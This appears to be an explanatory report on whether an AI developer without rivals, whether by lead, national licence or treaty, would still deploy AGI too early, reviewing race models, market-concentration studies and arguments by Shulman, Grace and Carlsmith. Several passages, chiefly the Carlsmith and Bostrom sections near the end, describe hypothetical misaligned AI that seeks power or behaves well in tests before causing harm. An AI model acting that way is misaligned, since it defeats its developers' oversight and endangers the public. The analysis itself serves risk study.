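# Deployment pressures on AI monopolists and international AGI consortia

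## What it means for an AI developer to have no rivals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Several leading AI companies, including OpenAI, have made building AGI their stated mission, and they compete closely. Many people who fear AGI attribute much of the danger to this competition. If one company spends another year on testing, a less careful one may release first, so each has a reason to hurry. Many plans for advanced AI therefore rest on the hope that a developer without rivals could take its time. But would such a developer wait until AGI was safe?

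A deployment pressure is anything that makes a developer better off, or feel better off, by deploying a system sooner. Rivalry is one example. People who disagree about the answer mostly disagree about how much pressure would remain without rivals.

### Deployment, and when it comes too early

Deploying a system means using it for real work. In external deployment, the users are outside the developer, such as customers or a government. In internal deployment, the developer uses the system in its own work, for instance to write code or run experiments. A sole developer might deploy a system only internally, holding back a product for years with general approval while the system did most of the company's research.

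A developer deploys an AI system early if it releases the system at a risk that someone weighing all the harms and benefits to everyone would refuse. Suppose another year of work would cut the chance of a disaster from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, but the world would lose some medical cures and economic growth by waiting. That person might choose to wait, or with other numbers might choose to release. No amount of testing would bring the risk to zero, so "safe" cannot mean free of risk, and a developer can release a system with known dangers without releasing it early.

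Much of the worry concerns misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. If a misaligned system could also do nearly all cognitive work, it might do damage far beyond the company that built it. Even internal deployment could lead to such damage if the developer had given the system unrestricted access to the company's computers.

### Three ways of being alone

A sole developer is the only company, state or joint body building the most advanced AI. It can hold that position because of a long lead, one country's law, or a treaty, and the rivals that remain are different in each case.

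A developer's lead is how long it could pause before the next developer caught up. A company with a two-year lead has no equal, but its rivals are all still working, so a pause of eighteen months would leave it only six months ahead. The leader also has to guess how long its lead is, because it can study its rivals' products but doesn't know what they are holding back. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that the leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, commerce or competition. A leader may therefore believe a rival is close behind when none is.

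A small lead in AI development could quickly become a large one. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, observes that the top few companies have been within months of one another for the last couple of years. She argues that once AI systems greatly speed up AI research, the same few months would mean a much larger gap in capability, because the leader's systems would get so much more done in that time. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company slightly ahead at that point would soon have AI vastly more powerful than all its competitors' systems. It might then keep its best system for internal use. Her argument depends on how fast AI-driven research would go, which nobody knows, but it describes how one developer could come to dominate today's close field without a law or a merger.

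A state could create a legal monopoly by licensing one company and forbidding the others, or by running the only permitted project itself. The nearest familiar arrangement is utility regulation. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes this as a system in which the government allows or even encourages one firm to dominate a market and then controls its prices and quality. Goldstein and Salib think this would be a disaster for AI, because even the best experts disagree deeply about which technical path will work, and the only way to find out is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. They object that a regulated monopoly would slow innovation, but someone who wanted slower progress might count that in its favour. They sympathise with that person's fears about AI but treat them as a separate issue from market power.

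Such a law would remove a monopolist's domestic rivals but not its foreign ones. For an American monopolist, those would chiefly be Chinese. According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Chinese models might still compete in the American market, because some Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the files of numbers that anyone with suitable computers can download and run. A domestic licence would not by itself keep those out. A monopoly in any other country would start behind the American developers. It would also have less computing power to draw on. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States, and about 10 per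 cent to China.

Only a treaty that banned all other projects would deal with foreign rivals as well. Several proposals for a joint project that multiple states would own and govern together include such a ban. Even then, rivals could remain in states that never signed or in secret laboratories, and a member might leave and take its knowledge with it. How serious a threat these rivals would be depends on how well inspectors could find a hidden project and how long that project would need to catch up. A developer with a monopoly under such a treaty, backed by good inspectors, comes closest to the one this report asks about, which could stop for years and find nobody ahead of it when it started again.

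### How close the field is in 2026

No developer is alone in any of these senses today. The best measure of the lead is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 standard tests into one score. Epoch AI used it in mid-2026 to calculate that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. Seventeen models took the lead between then and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

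The seven-week figure understates how long a company can stay ahead, because Epoch tracks individual models, and a company's new model can overtake its old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024 until o1 overtook it, and OpenAI held the lead for 194 consecutive days. Epoch also counts any rise in the top score, however small, as a change of leader, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. A company's lead has sometimes lasted half a year, which is still very short if the safety work on an AGI turns out to take several years.

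The lead kept changing through the autumn. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the index with 166 points, two more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, Astra was tied for first with Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2 came out. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from all three big American developers within ten days.

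A single score also hides differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when Astra led the overall index in September, it set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. If programming skill is what speeds up AI research, the company that leads the overall index may not be the one whose lead is about to grow.

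Open-weight models trail the leading closed models by a few months. Epoch AI compared the best open model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with the earlier record of closed models, and found an average lag of four months. Under a stricter test, which requires the open model's estimated score to be higher outright, the lag is six months. The average from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months. Epoch says the true gap may be wider because open models tend to do worse on private tests that their makers cannot practise for, and because the closed companies keep some of their best work unreleased. Mantell and Stewart report that in cybersecurity the best open model performs about as well as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier.

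Market share is a poor guide to whether an AI developer has rivals. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) found that the top systems of November 2024 were close substitutes. In a blind comparison of answers, users would have preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55 per cent of the time. OpenAI nevertheless had far more users and revenue because of its early start. A company with most of the customers may still be unable to pause for a few months without falling behind.

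### Whether the market tends towards one firm

If AI were a natural monopoly, a sole developer might emerge without a treaty or a breakthrough. A natural monopoly is a market in which one firm can supply the total output at a lower cost than two firms sharing it. Railways are the standard example, because a second track beside the first doubles the largest expense without increasing the freight carried.

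AI looks similar at first sight. Training a leading model is very expensive but answering one more question with it is cheap, so the average cost falls as the number of users grows. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, find large economies of scale and of scope (savings from using one model for many purposes), and a dependence on scarce computing power, data and talent. They warn that the market could tip towards one firm, but they became less confident as competitors caught up. They wrote their first draft in September 2023, when no other model matched GPT-4. Their spring 2024 version still held that the market for the most capable models "will have a tendency towards concentration". By November sixteen laboratories had passed the original GPT-4, and the revised paper said only that economies of scale "may" create such a tendency. It also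 described prices that barely covered the cost of running the models.

Goldstein and Salib reject the natural-monopoly argument because a fixed cost keeps rivals out only if it is large relative to the market, and they argue that training costs are not. They compare a training run of perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5 with the roughly $5 billion a year it takes to run OpenAI's models for users and the company's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. This is the weaker part of their case. They concede that the leading companies lose money, which they attribute to heavy spending on research and growth. But research is also a fixed cost of staying at the frontier, and a newcomer would have to pay for it too.

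Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that followers can imitate a leading model for much less money. The cost of training a model of a given quality has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $12.5 million in two years. Capability also rises slowly with computing power, so a follower can save most of the money by stopping a little short of the frontier. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, a better model that appeared less than two years later. Critics object that the DeepSeek figure excludes the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib answer that the GPT-4 figure also excludes research costs, and that anyone can now copy DeepSeek's result.

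Some scholars expect a second force towards monopoly, in which more users supply more data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib think this force has largely disappeared because developers now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts hard problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The main thing a company needs for this is good practice problems, which it can write without any customers. They add that the products differ in manner and strengths, so many customers will keep paying for more than one. They also point out that earlier studies, including Korinek and Vipra's, came before DeepSeek's release and the shift to reinforcement learning.

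Goldstein and Salib have the stronger argument about the current market, and Epoch's figures on open models support it. But this evidence shows only that no firm can charge monopoly prices for long, not that no firm can get far ahead. Imitation protects customers because a six-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, which would stop being true under the feedback loop that Cotra describes. A follower could still reproduce last spring's model for a few million dollars while the leader's newest system did the work of a vast research staff.

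### Why a conditional question matters now

The question about a sole developer is therefore hypothetical. Nobody can observe one, so the evidence has to come from theory, other industries, and AI companies that do have rivals, including those that called in 2026 for a slower pace.

Governments need to consider this question before a sole developer exists, because some of their choices would help to create one. States that license a national champion or sign a treaty for a single project give up competition and accept a great concentration of power in return for the chance of more careful development. Korinek and Vipra expect that a concentrated AGI market would give its owners unprecedented power, extending far beyond the economy. Planned Obsolescence argues that keeping several companies level would check that power, but that a tighter race would leave less slack for safety work. Cotra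 would prefer to make companies sell any model that they use internally. Such a rule would require a cautious sole developer to offer outsiders every model it deployed internally.

Concentrating power in one developer might be worth accepting if a developer without rivals would be patient, but it would bring little safety if that developer hurried anyway. If a lead opens as fast as Cotra thinks possible, there may be only months to find out whether the leading developer will be patient.

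## The view that rivalry is the main cause of early deployment

People who blame rivalry for early deployment claim that even careful developers in a race take risks they would refuse if they were alone. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of such races since at least 2013. The models strongly support the claim that competition can push a sensible developer into releasing a system it would rather keep testing, but they offer much weaker support for claims about what the same developer would do without competitors.

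All these models assume that more safety means less speed or strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) holds that developing AGI is faster and easier without regard for its safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in an actor's own interest, because the prize may be smaller than it looks and because racing makes opponents more likely to race. But its argument also depends on racers giving up some safety for a competitive advantage. If they do, a country that wrongly believes racing is in its interest is as dangerous as one that has good reasons to race.

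### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first AI, which they assume will be very powerful. Each team has a capability, c, which is its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins by building its AI first. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

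A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety. As µ shrinks, the teams become nearly equal and a slight cut in safety can be enough to win.

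If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 both choose full safety, and neither knows how capable either team is, each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth 1 to it, so the higher chance of winning adds 0.01 to its expected utility. The cut also creates a 1 per cent risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team wins, which subtracts 0.005. The team therefore gains overall by cutting safety, and the other team has the same incentive.

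As both teams become less safe, winning becomes less attractive, because the winner's AI is more likely to end in disaster. When both reach s = 0.5, another one-point cut gains a team 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and loses it 0.005. Neither team can now do better by changing only its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed at full safety.

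For n teams that know nothing about capabilities, the equilibrium safety level is s = µ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety. Halving the enmity in the example would remove the risk, while five teams at full enmity would face an 80 per cent chance of disaster. This is why Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and forming joint projects.

More information makes disaster more likely in the two-team example. The chance rises from one half to two thirds if each team knows its own capability, or if both teams know each other's. When all capabilities are public, the leader's choice depends on how far ahead it is. At full enmity, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, because if it took more precautions, the second team could win by taking none. A leader with an advantage of 1 can choose full safety without being beaten, so in this model a large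 enough lead removes the pressure to cut precautions, as a monopoly would.

A team with no rivals wins whatever it does. Its payoff is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is s and it chooses s = 1. (The formula for n teams does not cover this case, because it assumes that cutting safety raises the chance of winning.) But this result depends on what the model leaves out. In the model, precautions cost the lone team no money, delay loses it no revenue, and nobody outside is waiting for the AI. Any team can also achieve total safety. If each increase in safety cost money, the lone team would stop when the next increase cost more than it was worth. Armstrong and colleagues built their model to compare races, and a monopolist's choice of full safety is an assumption of that model, not a finding.

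### Releasing before the tests are finished

The teams in that model choose their safety once and learn nothing by waiting. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) instead use a two-period model in which two firms choose between releasing now and testing first. A firm that releases in the first period learns whether its system is safe and can withdraw it if it is not. A firm that waits runs private tests, which catch an unsafe system only some of the time, and then decides whether to release. An unsafe system harms society once released, and the firm is liable for part of the damage.

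A firm that releases a safe system one period before its rival keeps more than half the market after the rival arrives. Choi and colleagues give several reasons for this advantage, including user data, the use of a good model in building the next one, and customers' switching costs.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. A firm with the whole market earns 1 per period from a safe system and loses 4.5 from an unsafe one, so releasing without a test has an expected result of 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. If tests are perfect, two firms that coordinated would both wait for them. But suppose the firm that goes first would keep 70 per cent of the market instead of 50, and there is a 72 per cent chance that both systems are safe. Going first then adds 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.144, which is more than the expected loss. Each firm therefore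 releases untested, whatever it expects the other to do. They split the market evenly, and both end up worse off than if they had waited.

With a smaller advantage, each firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If the first firm would keep only 60 per cent of the market, going first is worth 0.072, and neither firm would do it alone. But a firm that expected its rival to release would also release, because sharing the market would halve each firm's expected loss, while waiting would leave it with the smaller share later. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

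A race becomes more likely as the first firm's advantage grows and as the two systems' risks become more alike. Choi and colleagues expect the risks to be alike because companies build their systems in similar ways. If one firm's system is safe, its rival's probably is too, so the rival will still be there to compete later.

Rivalry does not always cause haste in this model. When tests are poor and the two systems are alike, each firm would like the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe, so there can be too little early release. As the probability of an unsafe system rises, the firms go from racing, to holding back in the hope of learning from each other, to a point where neither would release early even if they coordinated. This is somewhat reassuring about very dangerous systems, but it depends on the firms knowing the danger, paying for enough of the damage,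 and being able to withdraw a bad system, which a misaligned AGI might prevent.

The strongest support for this view comes from Choi and colleagues. They show that when liability is set at the right level, two competing firms could still release too early, even if a single owner of both would choose the best release date for society. In that case rivalry is the whole cause. In their one-firm model, however, a monopolist can also release too early if liability is set at the wrong level.

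### How many rivals it takes

Polborn (2025) states the view most directly in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, concluding that the danger comes from having at least two competitors. In his model, each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the competition that follows, but they may cross an unknown threshold and cause a catastrophe for everybody. The player with the loosest restrictions determines everyone's risk, so a more careful player faces the same risk and only lowers its own chance of winning. In equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same level of restriction, which depends only on the player who is keenest to win.

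The resulting risk can be very high even when nobody values winning much. In Polborn's example, the prize is a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe. His formula for the safest equilibrium gives two players about a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe when the stronger technology has a moderate advantage, and about 42 per cent when even a slight edge nearly always wins. The risk is highest with two players. With five, the figures fall to about 4 and 32 per cent, because each player has less to gain from a small increase in strength.

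Armstrong and colleagues mostly found the opposite, that more teams meant more danger. So did a later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and raises the risk of doom if AGI arrives.

The disagreement matters for any plan to reduce the number of developers. Mergers that left one American and one Chinese project would be progress in the 2026 model and the worst possible result in Polborn's earlier one. Going from two developers to one looks much better in his earlier model, since a lone developer has no contest to win and keeps to the safe level. This result also depends on an assumption, which is that restrictions have no drawback for the developer, although Polborn acknowledges that they limit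 how useful an AI is. A lone developer that wanted a more useful AI would have a reason to loosen them.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude more cautiously that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. They also find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but that the effect on risk reverses at a critical market size. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, extra resources may make development safer when there are few firms, because each can then put resources into safety as well as capability. This suggests that limiting the number of developers might work best if the remaining ones were well funded.

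### Why greater danger need not slow a race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that even a terrible risk shared by everyone in a race would not frighten them into stopping. He considers two states that could each deploy AGI at a cost I. With probability π, the system is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intended, and the first state to deploy gains its whole value, V, while the other gets nothing. If the system is misaligned, both states suffer the same catastrophe, D. The leader's expected payoff is therefore πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D.

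The catastrophe appears in both expressions, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state will want to deploy first as soon as V is greater than I/π, however large D is. A state with no rival would compare deploying with not deploying, and then its own expected loss would count. A planner acting for both states would count the loss twice. If deployment costs 1 and the chance of alignment is 80 per cent, the system must be worth at least this much before each would deploy it:

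| Who decides | Catastrophe costs each state 20 | Catastrophe costs each state 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A state in a race | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| A state without a rival, counting its own loss | 6.25 | 11.25 |
| A planner counting both states' losses | 11.25 | 21.25 |

Tan calls the range between the first two rows the suicide region, where a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Doubling the damage widens this region because the state should be cautious in more cases but becomes no more cautious.

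A state's confidence in its own safety work makes this worse. Suppose it thinks its system has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 78. If the harm from a catastrophe is set at 20, the state's threshold drops from 1.25 to 0.75, because going first also seems to protect the world. If the harm is set at 50, the threshold drops to zero. Tan thinks this helps explain why founders who fear AI build it anyway, and he cites Elon Musk, who presented his company xAI as a correction to OpenAI and Google. The wish to protect the world from a worse developer is not greed, but it too would disappear if there were no other developer.

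Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that above the critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. Officials might reason the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that they could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

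Tan's result requires each state to believe that if it waits, the other will deploy at once and just as dangerously. If its restraint led the other to wait, waiting would reduce the risk and the catastrophe would no longer cancel out. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. He argues that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. But the Chicago model also describes a race, and in it a firm that credibly commits to going slowly can lead its competitors to slow down. The catastrophe therefore cancels out completely only when no such commitment is possible.

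Tan's thresholds are more useful for the question of a sole developer. If inspectors could show that no rival could deploy for a long time, he expects the leader to stop racing and return to an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. This would be a large improvement, moving the leader from the first row of the table to the second, but not to the third. If only two states are counted, rivalry accounts for half the gap between what a racing state does and what a planner would want. If ten states would each lose 20, the planner's threshold would be 51.25, and removing the rival would close only a tenth of the gap.

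### Shulman's argument about leaders

Carl Shulman, one of the three people behind the 2013 model, made the case without equations in an exchange with Matthew Barnett, who doubts that competition makes AI development much faster than it should be. Shulman mainly argues that a competitor weighs only the risk it adds to the risk from its rivals, not the whole risk it imposes on the world.

Suppose a rival is about to deploy a system with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a company could deploy first with a system whose chance is 12 per cent. Without the rival, the company would have to weigh its profits against the full 12 per cent, but because it expects to face a 10 per cent risk anyway, it weighs them against only the additional two percentage points. Shulman says that being slightly ahead can mean huge profits instead of bankruptcy for a company. For a state, and for some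 heads of AI companies who fear how others would use AGI, it can decide who holds power.

He also predicts that, if nobody pressed them, most AI company leaders who really believe they may build AGI would want a year or two for safety testing and engineering as they came close to it. He expects the American and Chinese governments would want the same if they had very powerful systems and evidence that those systems were misbehaving. This goes further than the models because it is a claim about what particular people actually want.

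Bueno de Mesquita offers a reason to take the prediction seriously. A firm that wants to slow down but would fall behind if it did so alone may ask for rules that bind everyone, which would explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while spending billions on the race. But asking for common rules is much easier than leaving a finished system unused for two years, and nobody has yet had the chance to do that without a rival.

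Shulman believes most companies and governments would reject an indefinite global ban even without competition, because they think the benefits of AI exceed the costs. He thinks this is true even of people who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. So in his version of the view, removing rivalry would delay deployment by a year or two. That would be enough time if the safety work took about that long, but not if it took ten years.

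He also grants that most heads of the very large technology companies see AI as ordinary business and do not believe in AGI at all. This is a serious gap in the argument, because an executive who thinks the system is just a better product has no reason to hold it back for two years of tests, even at a sole developer, where having no rivals would make the delay easier.

### What the view assumes about other motives

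These arguments show that a monopolist would be patient only if its other reasons for releasing are weak compared with the wish to win. A simple example gives this assumption some support. Suppose AGI would be worth 100 to a company today, and the company values money a year from now about 9 per cent less than money today. With no rival, a year's delay costs it 9. If a rival has an even chance of getting there first and taking everything, the delay costs it about 55, so rivalry is much the larger pressure.

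But a loss of 9 can still be enough to prevent a delay. Consider again a year of work that would cut the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. If a disaster would lose the company only its prize, releasing now is worth 97 to it and waiting is worth 90, so it releases now even without a rival. If the people in charge would count a disaster as a loss ten times the size of the prize, releasing now is worth 67 and waiting about 81, so they wait. A race would have hurried both companies, but without one the decision depends on how much of the damage the developer treats as its own.

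The view therefore holds only if a sole developer's leaders believe in the danger, would suffer most of the harm themselves, and can tolerate waiting for the rewards. The people around them must also allow the delay, but investors may want their money back, and a government may want the system for its armed forces. Rivalry explains part of this pressure, since armies want AI in good part because of what other armies might have. But people would still want profits this year, or a cure for their own illness, if there were no competitor.

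## The view that a sole developer would still deploy too early

Some researchers think those remaining motives would be enough to make a developer deploy too early even if it had no competitors. Their argument resembles the standard economic account of pollution. A factory owner keeps the profit but breathes only a little of the smoke, so the owner runs the factory more than the neighbours would like, even if no other factory exists. An AI developer likewise gains from deployment, while most of the harm, which is uncertain and may be decades away, would fall on other people. The developer would therefore accept more risk than is good for society, even without rivals.

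This conclusion also requires that the developer's share of the harm be smaller than its share of the benefits, because deployment benefits other people too. Suppose deploying a year sooner would be worth 100 to the world, of which the developer would keep 10. Waiting would cut the chance of a disaster by 4 percentage points, and a disaster would do 5,000 of damage. Waiting is then worth 200 to the world, more than the 100 from deploying sooner, so the world should wait. If the developer would bear 1 per cent of the damage, waiting is worth only 2 to it, less than the 10 it would keep, so it deploys. If it would bear 10 per cent, waiting is worth 20 to it, and it waits.

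Hardly anyone disputes that a developer gains from deployment. It may earn money from customers, satisfy a government or an army, advance a mission it believes in, justify what it has already spent, or keep up its momentum. But a developer can also gain by holding back. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the decision to publish an AI system's weights, concludes that a developer may restrict access more than is best for society. Restriction protects its subscription revenue and keeps users dependent on it, while outsiders lose the chance to use the system for their own defence. The same developer may publish too freely if it wants its system to become the standard and others bear the harm from misuse.

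### Katja Grace's 1 per cent example

The simplest form of the argument is in Katja Grace's *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022). She imagines someone who must either deploy the largest model yet built or try to call off the project. This person believes that models become a threat to humanity at some unknown scale, and sees a 1 per cent chance that this model has reached it. Calling off the project would badly damage their career. They value the future of humanity a lot, "but not ten times more than their ...", and so have reason to go ahead.

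If the person values their career at 1 and the future of humanity at 10, going ahead at a 1 per cent risk has an expected loss of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, compared with a loss of 1 if stopping ends their career. They would therefore go ahead at any risk below 10 per cent. To stop at 1 per cent, they would have to value humanity's future at more than a hundred careers. If just a thousand other people value the future as highly, their combined expected loss at a 1 per cent risk is equal to 100 careers, and the person imposes it to save one. The example leaves out any good the model would do for those people, but the benefits would have to be very large to offset that loss.

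This calculation does not involve a competitor, but Grace's separate argument about coordination does, and it works like Shulman's. If there is a 90 per cent chance that someone else would deploy an equally dangerous model anyway, stopping removes only a tenth of the 1 per cent risk, so the person would stop only if they valued humanity's future at more than a thousand careers. Without rivals, the threshold is a hundred careers, which is much lower but still ten times the value the person in the example places on humanity's future.

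Having no rivals also changes the example, because a sole developer can pause a project without abandoning it. If pausing removed the 1 per cent risk and sacrificed only a tenth of a career, anyone who valued humanity's future at more than ten careers would choose to pause. Grace's argument is therefore much stronger when the alternative is giving up AGI altogether than when it is a delay of a year or two.

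A sole developer's customers can also face the coordination problem. In another of Grace's examples, someone can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The client believes that such AI systems are gradually taking power from humanity, but hiring one adds very little to that and saves $9,900. A million clients who reasoned this way would save $9.9 billion, and a monopolist could capture much of that by raising its price.

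### How much of the harm the developer would bear

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports the claim that much of the harm falls on outsiders, and treats this as a separate problem from competition. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Its example is AI-generated sexual imagery made without the subject's consent, where the victims suffer harm that the company does not. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies' checks on their AI agents' work. Companies cut these checks to the minimum as their liability falls towards zero. That analysis assumes competing companies, but a single company would have the same reason to save on checks.

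A model with only one firm provides a better test. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, Sukwoong Choi (2026) considers a company that decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend on cybersecurity. Wider use earns more but makes a break-in more likely and more damaging. Unless losses are very mild, Choi's profit formula implies that the most profitable breadth of deployment is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), where θ is the AI's capability, μ is the company's readiness to use it, and λ is the severity of a break-in.

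With θ = 4 and μ = 3, a company that faces a severity of 1 chooses a breadth of 4. If counting outsiders' losses raises the severity to 2.25, and outsiders gain nothing from the company's AI, the best breadth for everyone is 2. The company then deploys twice as widely as it should, even though it has no rival.

The argument can fail under the same formula. A company that bears large losses itself deploys less than it would without risk, and once λ exceeds θ, a more capable system makes it deploy even less. Choi studies data breaches at companies that use AI, not disasters caused by AGI, and the result depends on companies giving more capable systems wider access than they can control. But it suggests that a sole developer that bore most of the harm might become more careful as its systems improved.

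The leaders of a sole developer could die in an AGI disaster, which gives them a reason to be cautious. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith grants that this is an important difference from climate change, where polluters suffer little and late. He notes that everyone who helped to make a doomsday virus would have a strong reason to keep it contained. But the leaders would be a handful of people among eight billion, so even if they lost everything, their loss would be a tiny share of the total harm. Fear for their own lives may be enough to stop them from deploying at a 30 per cent risk of disaster, but not at 1 per cent.

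Liability cannot make up the difference after such a disaster because, as Tan points out, nobody would be alive to pay. Tan suggests that a developer should set money aside beforehand and forfeit the money if it deploys without an independent safety certificate.

The share of harm that a sole developer takes into account also depends on who the developer is. The American government represents about 4 per cent of the world's people, so even if it gave full weight to all of them, it would ignore most victims of a global disaster. A joint project would ignore fewer victims as more states joined, provided the member governments represented their citizens' interests.

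### Whether the danger is distant or uncertain

Grace expects that in many scenarios a disaster would come at least decades after the decisions that caused it. She adds that people commonly care much less about future strangers than about themselves now, and that many say they don't care about humanity's long-run survival for its own sake. Someone who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year would give a disaster thirty years away less than a quarter of the weight of the same disaster today. In one of her examples, an AI system that single-mindedly mines coal could make money for a mining company for years before it had the resources to mine on a destructive scale.

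This part of the argument would be much weaker if AGI could cause a disaster within months of its release, because the leaders would be risking their own near future. A developer would be more tempted to risk a slow disaster, but everyone else would also have more time to notice and respond. The argument is therefore strongest for harm that builds up slowly and is hard to reverse.

Uncertainty about danger supports this view less than it may seem to. A developer that doesn't know whether its system is dangerous has good reason to wait and find out, and it loses less by waiting if it has no rivals. Uncertainty leads to earlier release only if the people in charge assume the system is safe until shown otherwise.

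A sole developer may find it easy to deploy too early because it decides on one release at a time. Carlsmith observes that a single deployment may add very little risk, but that many small risks accumulate. If each of twenty releases carries an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18 per cent. Carlsmith is considering many developers as well as a long period, but a sole developer could make all twenty releases.

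### Why useful systems would be hard to hold back

Carlsmith mainly asks why anyone would deploy a system that would seek power in ways its developers did not intend. He doesn't expect anyone to do so if the system's failures are obvious. If engineers could not stop planes from crashing, people would not fly, and a cleaning robot that killed the family cat would not sell. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. A monopolist would have less to fear from cancelled orders because its customers could not switch to a competitor, but it could still lose sales and face new regulation.

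Carlsmith worries more about systems that do well in tests and are obviously useful. Whether people deploy one depends partly on how safe they believe it is and partly on what they stand to gain or lose. He lists seven things that might attract them: profit, power, solving social problems, prestige, the excitement of discovery, keeping up with a competitor, and preventing someone else from deploying first. Only the last two require a rival, although people who want power often have one in mind. Some of the seven might attract even a developer that knew the system was misaligned, because the developer might make money before the system caused trouble, or expect to contain the trouble.

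To show how strong the attraction could be, Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees much cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees live in a laboratory and work for food and entertainment. They can design vaccines, cure cancer and plan military campaigns, but would seize power if that got them more of what they wanted. In a pandemic, people would press the scientists to use them. Some of the pressure comes from rivalry, because a politician or an army that refused the chimpanzees' help would lose to one that accepted it. But a cancer patient would want the cure even if no other laboratory had chimpanzees.

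Carlsmith also gives a reason to expect fewer disasters with one developer. When many organisations can build dangerous systems, some will probably be overconfident or reckless, even if most are careful. If each of ten independent developers had a 10 per cent chance of being reckless, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one was. With a sole developer the chance would be 10 per cent, but if that developer were reckless, nobody else's caution would matter.

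He is cautious about applying such reasoning to the real world. He notes that pharmaceutical companies compete to be first without a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation, liability and market forces. These could also restrain a monopolist. The argument therefore describes what a sole developer would do if nobody made it bear more of the harm.

### Bostrom's story of a trusted system

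In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, one of the three people behind the 2013 race model, described how people might come to release a dangerous system with confidence. The story also appears separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*.

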